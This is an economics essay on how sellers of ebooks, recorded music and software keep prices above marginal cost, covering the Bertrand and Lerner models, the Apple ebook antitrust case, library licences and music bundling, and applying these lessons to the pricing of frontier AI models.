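# What the pricing of ebooks, music and software suggests about pricing power for frontier AI models

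## Marginal cost, fixed cost and pricing power

Ebooks, recorded music and software are expensive to make and almost free to copy. In the simplest textbook account of competition, rival sellers cut their prices to the cost of supplying one more unit, which for these products is close to zero. Yet publishers, record companies and software firms have often charged far more, and many still do. Whether the companies that build advanced AI can do the same will affect how much they earn and how many of them survive, and therefore how hard they race one another.

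Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, such as one more download. A fixed cost, such as the cost of recording an album or writing a program, does not depend on how many units a firm sells. In *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, the economist Hal Varian observed that textbooks often assume a constant fixed cost and zero marginal cost, which is rare for physical goods but normal for information goods. He extended the point to computer chips. A chip plant can cost several billion dollars, while making one more chip costs a few dollars.

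AI has a similar but not identical cost structure. Frontier models are among the most capable general AI models available at a given time, and the companies that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called laboratories. Training a model means adjusting its internal parameters on very large amounts of text and other data. This is a fixed cost, because the laboratory pays the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests. Laboratories usually bill by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, so their marginal cost is roughly the cost of computing one more token. That cost is tiny but not zero, because every answer uses chip time and electricity, while copying a song uses hardly any.

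### Two sellers with the same product

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the undercutting process in 1883. In the Bertrand model, sellers offer identical products, each can supply the whole market, and customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Suppose that two firms have each spent $1 billion writing equivalent programs, that each copy costs $1 to supply, and that 500 million people will each buy one copy at any price up to $10.

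If both firms charge $10, each sells 250 million copies, earns $9 a copy above marginal cost, and has $1.25 billion left after the fixed cost. But either firm could charge $9.99 and take all 500 million customers. Its profit would rise to about $3.5 billion and its rival would lose $1 billion. The rival then has the same reason to cut its price to $9.98, and the price keeps falling in this way.

The cutting continues below $5, the price at which two firms that share the market just cover their costs, because a firm that moved from $5 to $4.99 would go from no profit to almost $1 billion. Below $3, even a firm that served every customer could not recover its fixed cost. Firms still have reason to undercut each other there, since the $1 billion is spent either way and selling copies for anything over $1 loses less than selling none. The cutting ends at $1, where each firm loses exactly its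 fixed cost. Neither can do better by changing its price alone, because a higher price would bring no customers and a lower one would lose money on every copy.

A firm that foresaw all this would not spend the second $1 billion, which would leave one seller able to charge $10. Large fixed costs and identical products therefore do not coexist for long. *Pricing Information* (1998), a set of university course slides, lists only two sustainable structures for information markets: a dominant firm or differentiated products, though the two can be combined. The problem is probably worse for AI laboratories than for the two firms above, because staying at the frontier means paying for training again with each new model.

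Telephone directories on CD-ROM came close to Bertrand's case. According to the slides, the telephone company Nynex charged $10,000 a disc for its New York directory in 1986. Then ProCD and Digital Directory Assistance entered, using Chinese labour at $3.50 a day. The price of a disc started again at $200, and competition forced it down to marginal cost. Copyright gives little protection to a list of names and numbers, so any firm could assemble one. The fall took time. According to the US Seventh Circuit appeals court's decision in *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996), ProCD spent more than $10 million compiling its database and sold it to the public for about $150 and to businesses for more.

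Encyclopedia prices also fell a long way, but they stayed above marginal cost. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian describe the case in *Information Rules* (1999), in a chapter also titled *Pricing Information*. The 32 printed volumes of the Encyclopedia Britannica cost $1,600. In 1992 Microsoft bought the rights to Funk & Wagnalls, a second-tier encyclopedia that had ended up in supermarkets, and turned it into a CD called Encarta, priced at $49.95. Britannica's sales dropped 83 per cent between 1990 and 1996. The company brought out its own CD at $200, and a teaching case by Backus and Cabral gives a list price of $59.95 by October 2001, still many times the cost of pressing a disc. Microsoft was then charging $74.95 for its fullest version of Encarta, and the printed Britannica still sold for $1,295. The differences between the two encyclopedias helped both sellers keep their prices above marginal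 cost.

### The Lerner rule

Pricing power is the ability to keep price above marginal cost without losing so many customers that profit falls. A seller's pricing power depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought for each 1 per cent change in price, which economists usually write without the minus sign. If a seller faces an elasticity of 5, raising its price by 1 per cent reduces the quantity it sells by about 5 per cent.

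The economist Abba Lerner formalised the link between elasticity and price in 1934. Call the price P, the marginal cost c, the quantity sold Q and the elasticity e. When the seller raises its price by 1 per cent, it gains 0.01 × P on each unit that it still sells, or about 0.01 × P × Q in all. It also loses e per cent of its sales, and each lost unit used to bring in P − c, so the loss is 0.01 × e × Q × (P − c). At the most profitable price the gain and the loss are equal. Cancelling terms leaves P = e(P − c), or

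(P − c)/P = 1/e

Profit is (P − c)Q − F, where P is price, c is marginal cost, Q is the quantity sold and F is the fixed cost. Setting its derivative with respect to price to zero gives Q + (P − c)(dQ/dP) = 0. Substituting the price elasticity of demand, e = −(P/Q)(dQ/dP), gives the markup rule (P − c)/P = 1/e. F drops out because it does not depend on price. A laboratory that spent $1 billion on training therefore has no reason to charge more than one that got the same model for half the money, if both face the same customers and rivals. The fixed cost does affect whether entering the market was worthwhile.

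Solving the rule for price gives P = c × e/(e − 1). An elasticity of 5 means a price of 1.25c, and an elasticity of 2 means a price of 2c. With the $1 marginal cost and $1 billion fixed cost from the earlier example, a seller facing an elasticity of 5 earns 25 cents a unit above marginal cost and has to sell 4 billion units to break even. At an elasticity of 2, the seller earns $1 a unit and needs to sell 1 billion. As e grows without limit, the price falls to c, which is Bertrand's result. The formula gives no valid price for an elasticity of 1 or less, where the seller should keep raising its price at least until elasticity exceeds 1.

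A product with zero marginal cost can still have a profitable price above zero. The formula would imply a price of zero only if elasticity were the same at every price. Along most demand curves, buyers become more sensitive as the price rises, and a seller with no marginal cost does best where e reaches 1. Varian (2018), in *Differential pricing and welfare*, gives the standard case of a straight-line demand curve. If the most that buyers will pay ranges evenly from nothing to $1, the most profitable price is 50 cents, and half of the potential buyers go without. Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson explain in *Bundling Information Goods* that a price of zero would reach everyone who wants the product but bring in no money to pay for developing it.

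The elasticity in Lerner's rule is the one an individual seller faces, which can be far higher than the whole market's. In a market of five sellers with 200 customers each, if all five raise their prices by 10 per cent, perhaps 50 customers stop buying. That is 5 per cent of the market, so the market's elasticity is 0.5. If only one seller raises its price by 10 per cent, it loses the 10 customers who stop buying and perhaps 90 more who move to a rival. It has lost half its customers, so its own elasticity is 5 and its best price is 1.25c. If moving were harder and only 30 customers left for a rival, the seller would lose 40 of its 200 customers. Its elasticity would then be 2 and its best price 2c, even though people wanted the product just as much as before.

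An extreme version of this gap appears in *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), a set of experiments with AI models as the sellers. In one of its markets, buyers take 1,000 units at any price up to 0.36, always from the cheapest seller, and marginal cost is 0.10. Market demand has zero elasticity below 0.36, so a lone seller would charge 0.36 and make a profit of 260. With two competing sellers, the equilibrium price is at most 0.126, and it is above marginal cost only because prices move in steps of 0.013. Together the two sellers would earn at most 26, a tenth of the lone seller's profit.

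Estimates of elasticity for AI need careful reading for the same reason. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens used through OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models, describes demand as inelastic overall, with businesses paying high prices for critical tasks and hobbyists choosing cheap models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, put short-run elasticities just above one. At exactly one, a price cut leaves customers' total spending unchanged, so this estimate implies that cheaper AI increases usage but raises spending only slightly. Laboratories should not put a short-run elasticity of 1.1 into Lerner's rule, which would give a price eleven times marginal cost, because the short-run figure leaves out customers who need six months to move their software to a rival's model. A laboratory that set prices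 as if those customers would never leave would probably regret it.

### Ways to keep price above marginal cost

Sellers can keep prices above marginal cost if they break one of the assumptions behind Bertrand's result: that products are identical, that customers can freely buy from the cheapest seller, that every seller can serve the whole market, or that sellers offer each item separately at the same price to everyone. Sellers of digital goods and AI models have several ways to break these assumptions.

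- Exclusive rights, such as copyright, stop a rival from selling the same song or program at all. ProCD lacked that protection for its listings and relied on licence terms instead.
- Control of the retail price. If a publisher sets the price of an ebook in every shop, shops cannot undercut each other on that title.
- Bundling, which means selling many items together for one price. It suits digital goods because one more item adds almost nothing to the seller's costs.
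- Versioning, which means selling better and worse versions of a product so that buyers sort themselves by what they will pay. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, started from the point that "cost-based pricing makes little sense" when nearly all the cost is fixed.
- Switching costs: what a customer loses in money, time or data by moving to another seller. A rival who is 5 per cent cheaper will not win a customer who would lose more than that by moving.
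- Scarce capacity. If the cheapest seller runs out, the remaining customers have to pay somebody else's higher price. This hardly arises with downloads, but inference needs chips, and a laboratory can run short of them.
- Staying ahead in quality. Jones and Mendelson (2011) modelled information goods that differ in quality and found that the leading firm behaves almost like a monopolist, even when anyone may enter the market. In software a better program costs no more to copy than a worse one, so the leader can afford to sell to nearly everyone. A better AI model often does cost more to run, which may weaken the result.

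Most of these tie the price to what the product is worth to the customer, as Shapiro and Varian advised in *Information Rules*. Their reasoning, as summarized in the Nautilus Institute's *Differentiation of Products and Pricing*, is that information costs a lot to produce and little to reproduce, so its production cost is a poor guide to its price.

### Falling prices, low margins and a small share of the value

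Prices can fall without any loss of pricing power, though commentary on AI often treats a falling price as a sign that sellers have none. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, 2026 version) reports that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If a seller faces a demand elasticity of 2 and its marginal cost falls from $1 to 10 cents, its profit-maximizing price falls from $2 to 20 cents, and it still keeps half of its revenue after covering marginal cost.

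Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of supplying what was sold, before research and training costs are deducted. If every unit costs the same to supply, gross margin equals the left-hand side of Lerner's rule, so an elasticity of 5 goes with a gross margin of 20 per cent and an elasticity of 2 with one of 50 per cent. The 1998 slides put Microsoft's margin at 92 per cent, which makes sense only if the cost of writing the software is left out. A firm with a good gross margin can still lose money. If it sells 800 million units at $2 each, with a marginal cost of $1 and a fixed cost of $1 billion, it has a gross margin of 50 per cent and loses $200 million.

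The share of value that a seller captures is a separate measure from its gross margin. The value a product creates is the most that its buyers would have paid, less the cost of supplying them. The slides illustrate this with Quicken, a personal-finance program, assuming that 1 million people would pay $60 for it and another 2 million would pay $20. Copies cost almost nothing to make, so the program can create about $100 million of value. At a price of $20 the seller collects $60 million from 3 million buyers, and those who would have paid $60 save $40 million in total. At $60 it also collects $60 million, from 1 million buyers, and the other 2 million go without. The gross margin is close to 100 per cent in both cases, but the seller gets only 60 per cent of the possible value. To get the rest it would have to charge the two groups different prices, which means telling them apart and stopping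 buyers from reselling the cheap copies. The Seventh Circuit also counted buyers' savings in the ProCD case, where it reasoned that a customer who valued the database at $200 and paid $150 was $50 better off.

Even a firm that ends up dominant may keep little of the profit. Varian argued that when size lowers costs, firms compete hard to become the biggest, and customers receive much of the future profit early through low prices. Amazon's customers benefited this way while the company was building its market share. Varian called a complete transfer of that profit to customers an extreme case, and warned that customers do much worse if nobody competes for the dominant position.

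It is hard to tell from prices alone whether AI laboratories charge more than marginal cost. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), a Toulouse School of Economics article on work by its economist Alex Smolin, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google charge developers a flat price per token. The article takes this as a sign that they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit, since in Smolin's model the price that creates the most total value is a flat one equal to marginal cost. But a seller who followed Lerner's rule and charged every developer the same would also post a flat price per token, set above marginal cost. Telling the two apart requires knowing the laboratory's costs.

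## Ebooks: who has the right to set the price

American publishers and retailers have sold ebooks under two kinds of contract, which differ mainly in who sets the retail price. The largest publishers switched from one to the other in 2010, switched back in 2012 and 2013 under pressure from the US government, and began to switch again in late 2014. Making a copy cost almost nothing throughout, so copying costs cannot explain the changes in price.

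### Wholesale and agency terms

Under wholesale terms, the publisher suggests a list price and charges the shop a wholesale price, typically about half the list price of the hardcover. The shop then sets the price readers pay, and keeps the difference or bears the loss. Under agency terms, the publisher sets the price readers pay. The shop sells the book on the publisher's behalf and keeps a commission, which was 30 per cent in the contracts Apple offered.

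In *United States of America v. Apple Inc., et al* (2013), Judge Denise Cote of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York described the pricing of one ebook. The publisher charged a wholesale price of $13, which corresponds to a hardcover list price of about $26, and Amazon sold the ebook for $9.99.

| Terms | Reader pays | Publisher receives | Shop keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale, at Amazon's price | $9.99 | $13.00 | −$3.01 |
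| Agency, matching Amazon's price | $9.99 | $7.00 | $2.99 |
| Agency, at Apple's price cap | $12.99 | $9.10 | $3.89 |

When such a title moved from wholesale terms at $9.99 to agency terms at $12.99, the reader paid $3.00 more, the publisher received $3.90 less, and the shop went from losing $3.01 a copy to making $3.89. The publishers wanted this change and Amazon fought it. Russell Grandinetti, an Amazon vice president in charge of the Kindle, told Penguin he did not understand why it was working so hard to receive less money on each sale.

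### Amazon's $9.99 bestsellers

Amazon launched the Kindle in late 2007 and charged $9.99 for many new and bestselling ebooks. At first this roughly covered what it paid publishers. According to *E-book Pricing and Vertical Restraints* (De los Santos and Wildenbeest, 2017), a hardcover listed at $25 had a digital list price 20 per cent lower, or $20, and Amazon paid half of that, or $10. In 2009 publishers withdrew the ebook discount, hoping the higher wholesale price would push Amazon to charge more. Amazon kept its price at $9.99 and sold at a loss.

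Those publishers now received as much for an ebook as for a hardcover, and had nothing to print or ship, so Amazon's discounts did not cost them money on each sale. They worried that, over time, readers might decide a book was worth $10 and the bookshops that displayed and sold hardcovers might close. They also worried that Amazon, which then sold nearly nine in ten ebooks, might demand lower wholesale prices or sign up authors itself.

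Four publishers also delayed some ebooks until after the hardcover release, or announced that they would. *E-books* (Gilbert 2015), an industry survey by an economist who had consulted for the Justice Department in the Apple case, describes a study of these delays by Hu and Smith. The study found that, on average, publishers permanently lost ebook sales and gained few hardcover sales, though many readers of the most popular titles bought the printed book. Penguin's own research also found that delayed ebooks never made up their lost sales. John Sargent, the head of Macmillan, told an author that delaying ebooks "actually makes no damn sense at all really".

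### Apple's price-matching clause

Apple wanted to open an ebook shop alongside its first iPad in early 2010, and it did not want to compete with Amazon on price. In the first week of January, its negotiator, Eddy Cue, sent the six largest publishers a proposal for agency terms, under which publishers would set prices up to a cap. The cap came to $12.99 or $14.99 for many books that Amazon was selling at $9.99. Under the proposal, every other shop selling new titles would also have to move to agency terms.

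Apple's lawyers soon replaced this last demand with a most-favoured-nation (MFN) clause, a promise that Apple would get terms at least as good as any competitor's. If another shop sold a new release for less, the publisher had to lower the price in Apple's shop to match, and Apple would still take its 30 per cent. If a publisher left Amazon on wholesale terms and Amazon sold a book at $9.99, the publisher would receive $13 for each copy Amazon sold but only $7 for each copy Apple sold, so it would lose $6 whenever a reader moved from Amazon to Apple. To avoid this loss and still raise prices, the publisher had to take control of Amazon's prices too. Cue told colleagues, according to a memorandum that one of them wrote, that "any decent MFN forces the model".

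No publisher thought it could win that fight alone. The publishers' chief executives dined together about once a quarter in private rooms of New York restaurants, without lawyers, and regularly discussed Amazon's pricing. Five of the six publishers signed with Apple in time for the iPad's launch on 27 January, but Random House, the largest, did not. When a reporter asked Steve Jobs why anyone would pay Apple $14.99 for a book that cost $9.99 at Amazon, he answered, "The price will be the same."

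The next day Sargent flew to Seattle and told Amazon that it could accept agency terms or wait seven months for the Kindle editions of Macmillan's new books. Amazon responded by removing the buy buttons from Macmillan's printed and electronic books. Three days later it gave in, explaining on its website that Macmillan had "a monopoly over their own titles". All five publishers were making the same demand, and Grandinetti testified that Amazon would not have negotiated if Macmillan had been the only one.

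Amazon's prices for the five publishers' ebooks rose by an average of 18.6 per cent within about two weeks of the switch, and by 42.7 per cent for *New York Times* bestsellers, while prices for Random House's ebooks stayed around $8. Over the first five months, the five publishers priced 85.7 per cent of their new releases on Amazon within 1 per cent of Apple's caps. They also raised prices on older books, which the caps did not cover. Orley Ashenfelter, an economist who testified for the government, compared the six months before and after the change, using Random House for comparison. He estimated that prices rose by 16.8 per cent and sales fell by 14.5 per cent, so readers spent almost exactly as much in total as before, which implies an elasticity of about 1. The publishers were selling fewer copies and, on Gilbert's estimate, earning 15.1 per cent less on each.

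### United States v. Apple

In April 2012 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Apple and the five publishers for conspiring to raise prices. All five publishers settled, and Apple went to trial in June 2013. In July Judge Cote ruled that Apple had organized the conspiracy and that it would not have succeeded as it did without Apple.

The offence was that competing publishers had agreed, through Apple, to impose agency contracts and most-favoured-nation clauses together. As Gilbert points out, the government did not object to these terms as such. Many industries use both, and a publisher acting on its own could lawfully have proposed them to Amazon. On appeal, Apple disputed that it had joined such an agreement, since its own contracts were all vertical, meaning between a supplier and a shop. The appeals court upheld the ruling on 30 June 2015. According to the law firm Mintz's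 *Second Circuit Continues the Ebook Saga by Affirming Apple's Role* (2015), the judges held that the vertical contracts formed part of a horizontal conspiracy, one among competitors, and that such a conspiracy is illegal in itself, without weighing its benefits against its harms. Judge Debra Ann Livingston wrote the main opinion, *United States v. Apple, Inc* (2015). Judge Raymond Lohier joined all but one part of it, and Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented.

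In Apple's favour, its arrival gave readers another shop and publishers an alternative to a retailer that dominated the market. Apple also said that ebook prices had fallen overall in the two years after its shop opened. Judge Cote was not persuaded, because Apple's experts had not allowed for other changes in a young market, such as the growth of self-publishing. She was probably right, since the five publishers' prices rose quickly while Random House's did not.

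### What changing the contract did to prices

The settlements created an unusually good opportunity to measure the effect of the contract. For two years the five publishers could not stop shops from discounting their ebooks. The new terms were close to the old wholesale ones, except that a shop's total discounts on a publisher's ebooks could not exceed the total commission it earned on them. The publishers also switched to these terms on different dates, from HarperCollins on 10 September 2012 to Penguin on 1 September 2013. Random House, which had adopted agency terms by itself in 2011 and had since merged with Penguin, switched on the same day.

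De los Santos and Wildenbeest collected daily prices for more than 2,000 current and former *New York Times* bestsellers during 2012 and 2013. They measured how each publisher's prices changed after its contract returned the right to set prices to the shops, and compared this with the change in prices at publishers that had not yet switched. The method assumes that all the publishers' prices would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found that the switch lowered prices by 18 per cent at Amazon and 8 per cent at Barnes & Noble, the second-largest seller.

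The result held up well. Prices of the printed editions of the same books hardly changed. Adding smaller publishers, which had used wholesale terms all along, raised the estimated falls to 21 per cent and 10 per cent. The estimate for Penguin is the least certain, because Penguin's prices dropped twice in the months before its change. The estimated fall is about 20 per cent with those earlier drops included and about 5 per cent without them.

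Prices could have fallen because the agency contracts ended or because the conspiracy ended. Random House had not taken part in the conspiracy, yet its prices fell by about as much as the other publishers' when it gave up agency terms. The three publishers that settled immediately also kept their prices high until their new contracts took effect. This suggests that agency contracts kept prices up, and that the conspiracy mattered because it got Amazon to accept them.

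Foros, Kind and Shaffer argued that prices end up higher when the side facing less competition sets them, whereas textbook theory usually predicts higher prices when shops set them, because a shop adds its own margin to the publisher's. Shops were competing hard over the same bestsellers, while the publishers' own chief executives testified that they did not compete with each other on price. De los Santos and Wildenbeest found some support for the competition argument. They estimated that when shops rather than publishers set the price, Amazon's prices fell by about 14 per cent for non-fiction and about 26 per cent for romance novels. Romance novels are easier to substitute for one another, so shops would be expected to compete harder over them.

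Not every retailer changed its prices much after regaining the right to set them. At Books-A-Million, a smaller chain, average prices barely moved, apparently because the chain wanted to charge about what the publishers had been charging.

### Why Amazon sold at a loss

Amazon went back to discounting ebooks heavily once it could. In June 2014 it was selling roughly 15 per cent of the large publishers' ebooks at less than 70 per cent of list price, most likely at a loss, and bestsellers were overrepresented among them.

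Amazon's public explanation was that readers are very sensitive to price. It said that cutting an ebook from $14.99 to $9.99 raised sales by 74 per cent, an elasticity of about 2.2. If that is right, the lower price brings in about 16 per cent more revenue from readers, and since extra copies cost almost nothing to make, publishers and shops could both earn more. But price sensitivity cannot explain why a shop would pay $13 for an ebook and sell it for $9.99, because every extra sale adds to the loss.

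A common alternative explanation is that Amazon priced ebooks low to sell Kindles, and perhaps planned to raise prices once readers were tied to the device. Reimers and Waldfogel (2017), in *Throwing the Books at Them*, tested this by comparing ebooks with printed books, which need no device. They used more than 150,000 hourly observations of bestsellers' prices and sales ranks from 2012 and 2013, and checked Amazon's margins against Lerner's rule. If the Kindle were the reason for low prices, only ebooks should look too cheap, but printed books did too. De los Santos and Wildenbeest report that an earlier version of the paper estimated ebook elasticities between 0.39 and 0.53, so low that Amazon would have earned more on these books by charging more. These estimates are rough because sales ranks are an imperfect guide to sales, but they are far below 2.2.

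Other economists doubted that Amazon's low prices would last. Justin Johnson argued that a retailer on wholesale terms would keep prices low until enough readers were locked in, and then raise them. Germain Gaudin and Alexander White suggested in *On the Antitrust Economics of the Electronic Books Industry* that Amazon had already lost its main reason for discounting once people could read its ebooks on devices like the iPad. They predicted that a return to wholesale terms would push prices up further, but prices fell. Johnson's argument is harder to test because it concerns the long run, and two years may not have been enough.

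The most convincing explanation for Amazon's below-cost ebook prices is Gilbert's, that cheap books brought people to Amazon's website, where they bought other things. This fits the evidence that Amazon also underpriced printed books. Amazon may also have wanted to press publishers to accept lower wholesale prices. In either case, it could afford to sell ebooks at a loss because they were a small part of its business.

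### Back to agency terms, and back to court

In October 2014, Simon & Schuster reached a new contract with Amazon that let the publisher set ebook prices again, with some incentives to keep them low. Hachette followed in November after a bitter dispute, during which Amazon stopped taking advance orders for Hachette's printed books. *Agency Pricing and Bargaining* (De los Santos, O'Brien and Wildenbeest, 2016) found that ebook prices then rose substantially at Amazon and stayed roughly flat at Barnes & Noble.

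The publishers did not need to act together this time, and Amazon had made that harder by insisting in 2010 that the five contracts end on different dates. Gilbert suggests that Amazon had less reason to resist by 2014 because it had secured its position and ebook sales were no longer growing quickly. If so, the 2010 conspiracy may only have brought agency pricing forward by a few years.

Litigation over these contracts was continuing in 2026. According to Magistrate Judge Valerie Figueredo, in *In re Amazon.com, Inc. eBook Antitrust Litigation*, 15 people who had bought ebooks between 2017 and 2021 sued Amazon and the five largest publishers in January 2021. The buyers say the publishers colluded with Amazon and helped it keep its monopoly, whereas the Apple case was about publishers colluding against Amazon. Hershberger (2026), in *E-Book Pricing Antitrust Case Against Amazon May Become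 Class Action*, calls the suit "improbable" and reports that a court dismissed the original version in 2022 before the plaintiffs filed an amended one. The plaintiffs put the overcharge at $740 million since 2017.

In June 2026 Amazon asked the court not to let the case proceed on behalf of all affected buyers, arguing that the plaintiffs had failed to show harm across the whole group, as May (2026) reported in *Amazon pushes to block class certification in US e-book antitrust case*. By early October a magistrate judge had recommended letting it proceed for a class of more than 30 million readers, according to Law360's *Amazon E-Book Readers Near Cert. Of 30M Antitrust Class*. A district judge can accept or reject that recommendation. If the total alleged overcharge applies to the same 30 million readers, it comes to less than $25 each over roughly nine years. It would be difficult to infer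 from such a small amount alone that Amazon had much power over prices.

### Library licences that expire

Library ebooks are a clearer case of publishers limiting access to something that costs nothing to copy. A US library that buys a printed novel can lend it until it falls apart, without asking the publisher. To lend an ebook, it usually has to buy a licence on terms the publisher sets.

Most large publishers let a library lend each licence to only one reader at a time, so popular ebooks have waiting lists even though the library's supplier could send them to every cardholder at once. The licences also expire. For example, in 2011 HarperCollins limited each one to 26 loans, after which the library had to pay again. It said this would allow about a year of lending for the most popular titles. Penguin Random House moved to two-year licences in 2018. In 2019 Macmillan limited each library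 system to one copy of a new ebook for the first eight weeks. Libraries boycotted the company, and it dropped the policy in March 2020.

Macmillan was charging $60 for a two-year licence at the time. With two-week loans and no gaps between readers, a library could lend the ebook 52 times, at about $1.15 a loan. If interest faded after ten loans, each would have cost $6. The publisher's costs would have been the same either way. These limits make the library version worse than a bought ebook because the reader has to wait, so impatient people who can afford it still buy their own copy.

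Maryland tried to override such terms with a 2021 law requiring publishers to license ebooks to libraries on reasonable terms. A federal judge struck it down in 2022, ruling that federal copyright law leaves that choice to the copyright owner.

### What would have to be true of AI models

The price of an ebook depended on who set it, not only on the cost of copying it. A bestseller could cost $9.99 when Amazon set the price and $12.99 a few weeks later when the publisher did. The right to set prices was valuable to publishers because each controlled books that readers could not get elsewhere. Amazon briefly refused to sell Macmillan's novels, but it could not supply them without Macmillan.

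An AI laboratory generally has the right to set the price of its own model, even if a cloud platform that resells the model takes a share of the revenue. It is much less clear that the model is as hard to replace as a publisher's books. Someone who wants the new Stephen King novel will rarely accept a different thriller because it is $3 cheaper, but a company that wants 10,000 invoices summarized may be happy with any model that does the job. In that case, the laboratory's right to set its price would not let it charge much more than its rivals.

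## Recorded music: from single tracks to the subscription bundle

Copyright gives record companies control over their recordings, as it gives publishers control over their novels. But from 1999, anyone with an internet connection could get most popular songs free, without permission. Record companies' revenue fell for most of the next 15 years and then recovered. Meanwhile, the usual way to pay for music changed from the album to the single track and then to the monthly subscription.

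IFPI, the industry body for record companies worldwide, publishes yearly figures for the revenue that reaches labels, distributors and artists, not what listeners spend. The table combines IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) with the older IFPI series in the Hungarian Central Statistical Office's *International Music Day* (2024). Amounts are in billions of dollars, and the last column includes fees from broadcasters, films and advertising.

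| Year | CDs, vinyl and other physical formats | Downloads | Streaming | All revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 22.2 |
| 2014 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| 2025 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 31.7 |

The 2025 total is a record only before adjusting for inflation. The industry's 1999 peak of $22.2 billion is worth about $43 billion in 2025 dollars, based on US consumer prices, so 2025 revenue was roughly a quarter lower. Paid streaming accounts had 837 million users in 2025, and rights holders received about $20 per user that year.

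### Albums and free copies

An album is a bundle of songs. Suppose a listener would pay $6, $5 and $4 for three songs on a CD and nothing for the other nine. She would pay up to $15 for the CD, but if the label sells the songs separately at 99 cents each, it gets only $2.97 from her. In the 1990s American record companies often did not release a hit as a cheap single, so people who wanted it had to buy the album.

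Napster, a program released in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. It closed in 2001 after record companies won a court order against it, but similar programs took its place. Free copies limited what record companies could charge. Suppose a listener values a song at $3, and thinks a pirated copy is worth $2.10 to her after allowing for the time it takes to find, the chance of a bad file and the risk of a lawsuit. She will buy the song only if it costs 90 cents or less. The record company is still the only lawful seller, but it has lost 70 per cent of what it could once have charged her. (AI laboratories face a related problem when a rival trains a cheaper model on their outputs, which is known as distillation.)

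Record companies tried to deter copying by taking legal action against about 35,000 Americans over five years. They also had to make buying easier, which took longer.

Economists disagreed about how much file sharing reduced sales. People buy and copy the same popular albums, so a simple comparison makes copying look good for sales. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007), in *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, tried to avoid this problem by using the timing of German school holidays. They recorded 1.75 million downloads in late 2002 and compared them with weekly US sales of 680 albums. Germans supplied many of the files that Americans copied, and German teenagers had more time online during holidays, so copying became easier for Americans in some weeks for reasons unrelated to an album's popularity in the US. They found an effect on sales that they could not distinguish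 from zero.

In *Testing File Sharing's Impact on Music Album Sales in Cities* (2008), Stan Liebowitz compared 99 American cities in 1998 and 2003 and reached the opposite conclusion, that file sharing had caused the entire decline in sales and prevented growth that would otherwise have taken place. He also criticized the holiday method, arguing that German pupils accounted for too little of American downloading for their holidays to be very informative.

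Liebowitz was probably closer to the truth. *Music for a song* (Waldfogel and Shiller, 2007) reports that by 2007 most observers held file sharing responsible for the fall in revenue. Physical sales fell from $22.2 billion in 1999 to $18.4 billion in 2003, before lawful downloads were large enough to appear in IFPI's figures, so a switch from albums to single paid tracks cannot explain that part of the decline. His claim that file sharing caused the whole decline is harder to accept. People had been buying CDs to replace their old records, which could not go on forever, and a comparison of cities can only roughly separate the effect of file sharing from that of everything else people began to do online.

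Both studies counted copies sold but did not measure whether free copying also held down the price of those copies, which matters as much for pricing power.

### Ninety-nine cents a song

Apple opened the iTunes Music Store in 2003 and charged US customers 99 cents for every song. It reportedly paid the record companies 70 cents of that. Some labels wanted to charge more for hits, and in 2007 a few declined to renew their contracts for that reason. In April 2009 Apple moved to three prices: 69 cents, 99 cents and $1.29. Kiesling pointed out in *Itunes and Music Price Discrimination* that the record companies, not Apple, chose which price applied.

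To find out how much money sellers gave up by charging a single price for songs, Shiller and Waldfogel (2009), in *Music for a Song*, surveyed 463 undergraduates at the Wharton business school in January 2008 and another 433 a year later. Each student listed the most they would pay for each of 50 songs, mostly current hits. The researchers fitted smooth curves to the answers and calculated how much sellers would earn under different ways of pricing, treating the cost of a copy as zero.

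In 2008, the average student valued the 50 songs at about $60 in total. At the most profitable single price, the seller collected 27 per cent of that value and the students kept 44 per cent. The other 29 per cent was lost because students went without songs they valued at less than the price.

Setting a separate price for each song, roughly what the labels wanted, would have raised revenue by only 3 per cent. In 2008, differences between songs accounted for 4 per cent of the variation in what students would pay, while differences between students accounted for 40 per cent. A separate price for each student would have raised revenue by more than half, but a shop has no way of knowing what each customer would pay.

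Shiller and Waldfogel's students were not typical listeners, and they could say a song was worth $2 without having to pay $2 for it. But their answers did predict behaviour. Excluding songs obtained through file sharing, students owned about 20 per cent of the songs they valued just below 99 cents and about 50 per cent of those they valued at 99 cents.

The instructions also told students to imagine that each song had only one authorized source and to ignore existing prices. The most profitable single prices in the study, $2.30 in 2008 and $1.46 in 2009, are therefore closer to what a seller could charge if nobody could copy music for free. The actual price was 99 cents. Piracy may explain part of the gap, and Apple also had reason to keep songs cheap because it sold the iPod music player.

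*An empirical analysis of digital music bundling strategies* used sales data and a price experiment instead of a survey. It estimated that charging different prices for different songs while cutting album prices would raise the labels' revenue by 18 per cent and buyers' gains by 23 per cent, compared with uniform pricing. Because the estimate combines the two changes, the cheaper albums may account for much of the increases, and song-by-song pricing might achieve little alone.

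### When a bundle earns more

Suppose a label sells two albums to two buyers. Buyer A would pay $9 for the first and $3 for the second, and Buyer B would pay the reverse. If another copy costs nothing to make and the label sells the albums separately, it does best by charging $9 for each, which sells one copy of each and earns $18. At $3 each, it would sell four copies and earn $12.

Both buyers value the pair at $12, so if the label sells the two albums together at that price, both buy and it earns $24. The buyers value each album differently but the pair equally, so the label can use a single price to collect the full amount each would pay.

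Bundling loses its advantage when copies are expensive to supply. The bundle supplies four albums and separate sale supplies two, so if each album costs c dollars to supply, the bundle's profit is 24 − 4c and the profit from separate sale is 18 − 2c. The two are equal when c is 3, and separate sale is more profitable when c is higher.

| Cost of supplying one album | Profit from separate sale | Profit from the bundle |
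|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18 | $24 |
| $3 | $12 | $12 |
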